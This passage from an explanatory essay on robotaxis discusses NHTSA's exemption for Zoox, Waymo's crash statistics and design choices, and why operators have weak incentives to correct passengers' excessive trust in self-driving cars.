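Federal oversight has concentrated on the car's performance. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the American law firm Baker Donelson, describes the exemption that let Zoox operate a robotaxi with no manual controls. The exemption depends on continued data reporting as part of closer oversight. Passengers can use such data to decide when to ride only if someone publishes it in a form they can understand.

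### The operator's case for brevity

Waymo's designers have a good argument for showing less. Passengers don't want to see every laser return, and bright colours and frequent sounds irritated them or risked irritating them. A car that reported every uncertainty would mostly worry people who could do nothing about it.

Waymo's crash data also suggest that fairly high trust is appropriate. In 96 million driverless miles to June 2025, Waymo reports between 79 and 91 per cent fewer crashes than an average human driver in three categories: those that set off an airbag, injured someone, or caused serious injury or worse. These figures are better evidence of the car's general safety than thirty correct reports of pedestrians would be. But they are averages, and the recalls show that a car with a good overall record can still handle particular situations badly.

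The operator's and the rider's interests differ in those situations. An anxious passenger may call support, end the trip or choose another service next time. With a million rides a month, a new warning that led one rider in 200 to call would produce 5,000 extra calls a month. A passenger who trusts the car too much at roadworks costs the company nothing on most days. If the car does crash there, less trust on her part would not usually have prevented it. The company therefore has strong reasons to make the car safe but much weaker ones to correct excessive trust.

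Powell said that people "tend to trust our technology pretty quickly". If so, experienced riders may need less reassurance and more help in telling easy rides from hard ones. After the flood, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive when the weather made flooding more likely, so it evidently has some of the information it would need to tell riders on the booking screen that a route is harder than usual.
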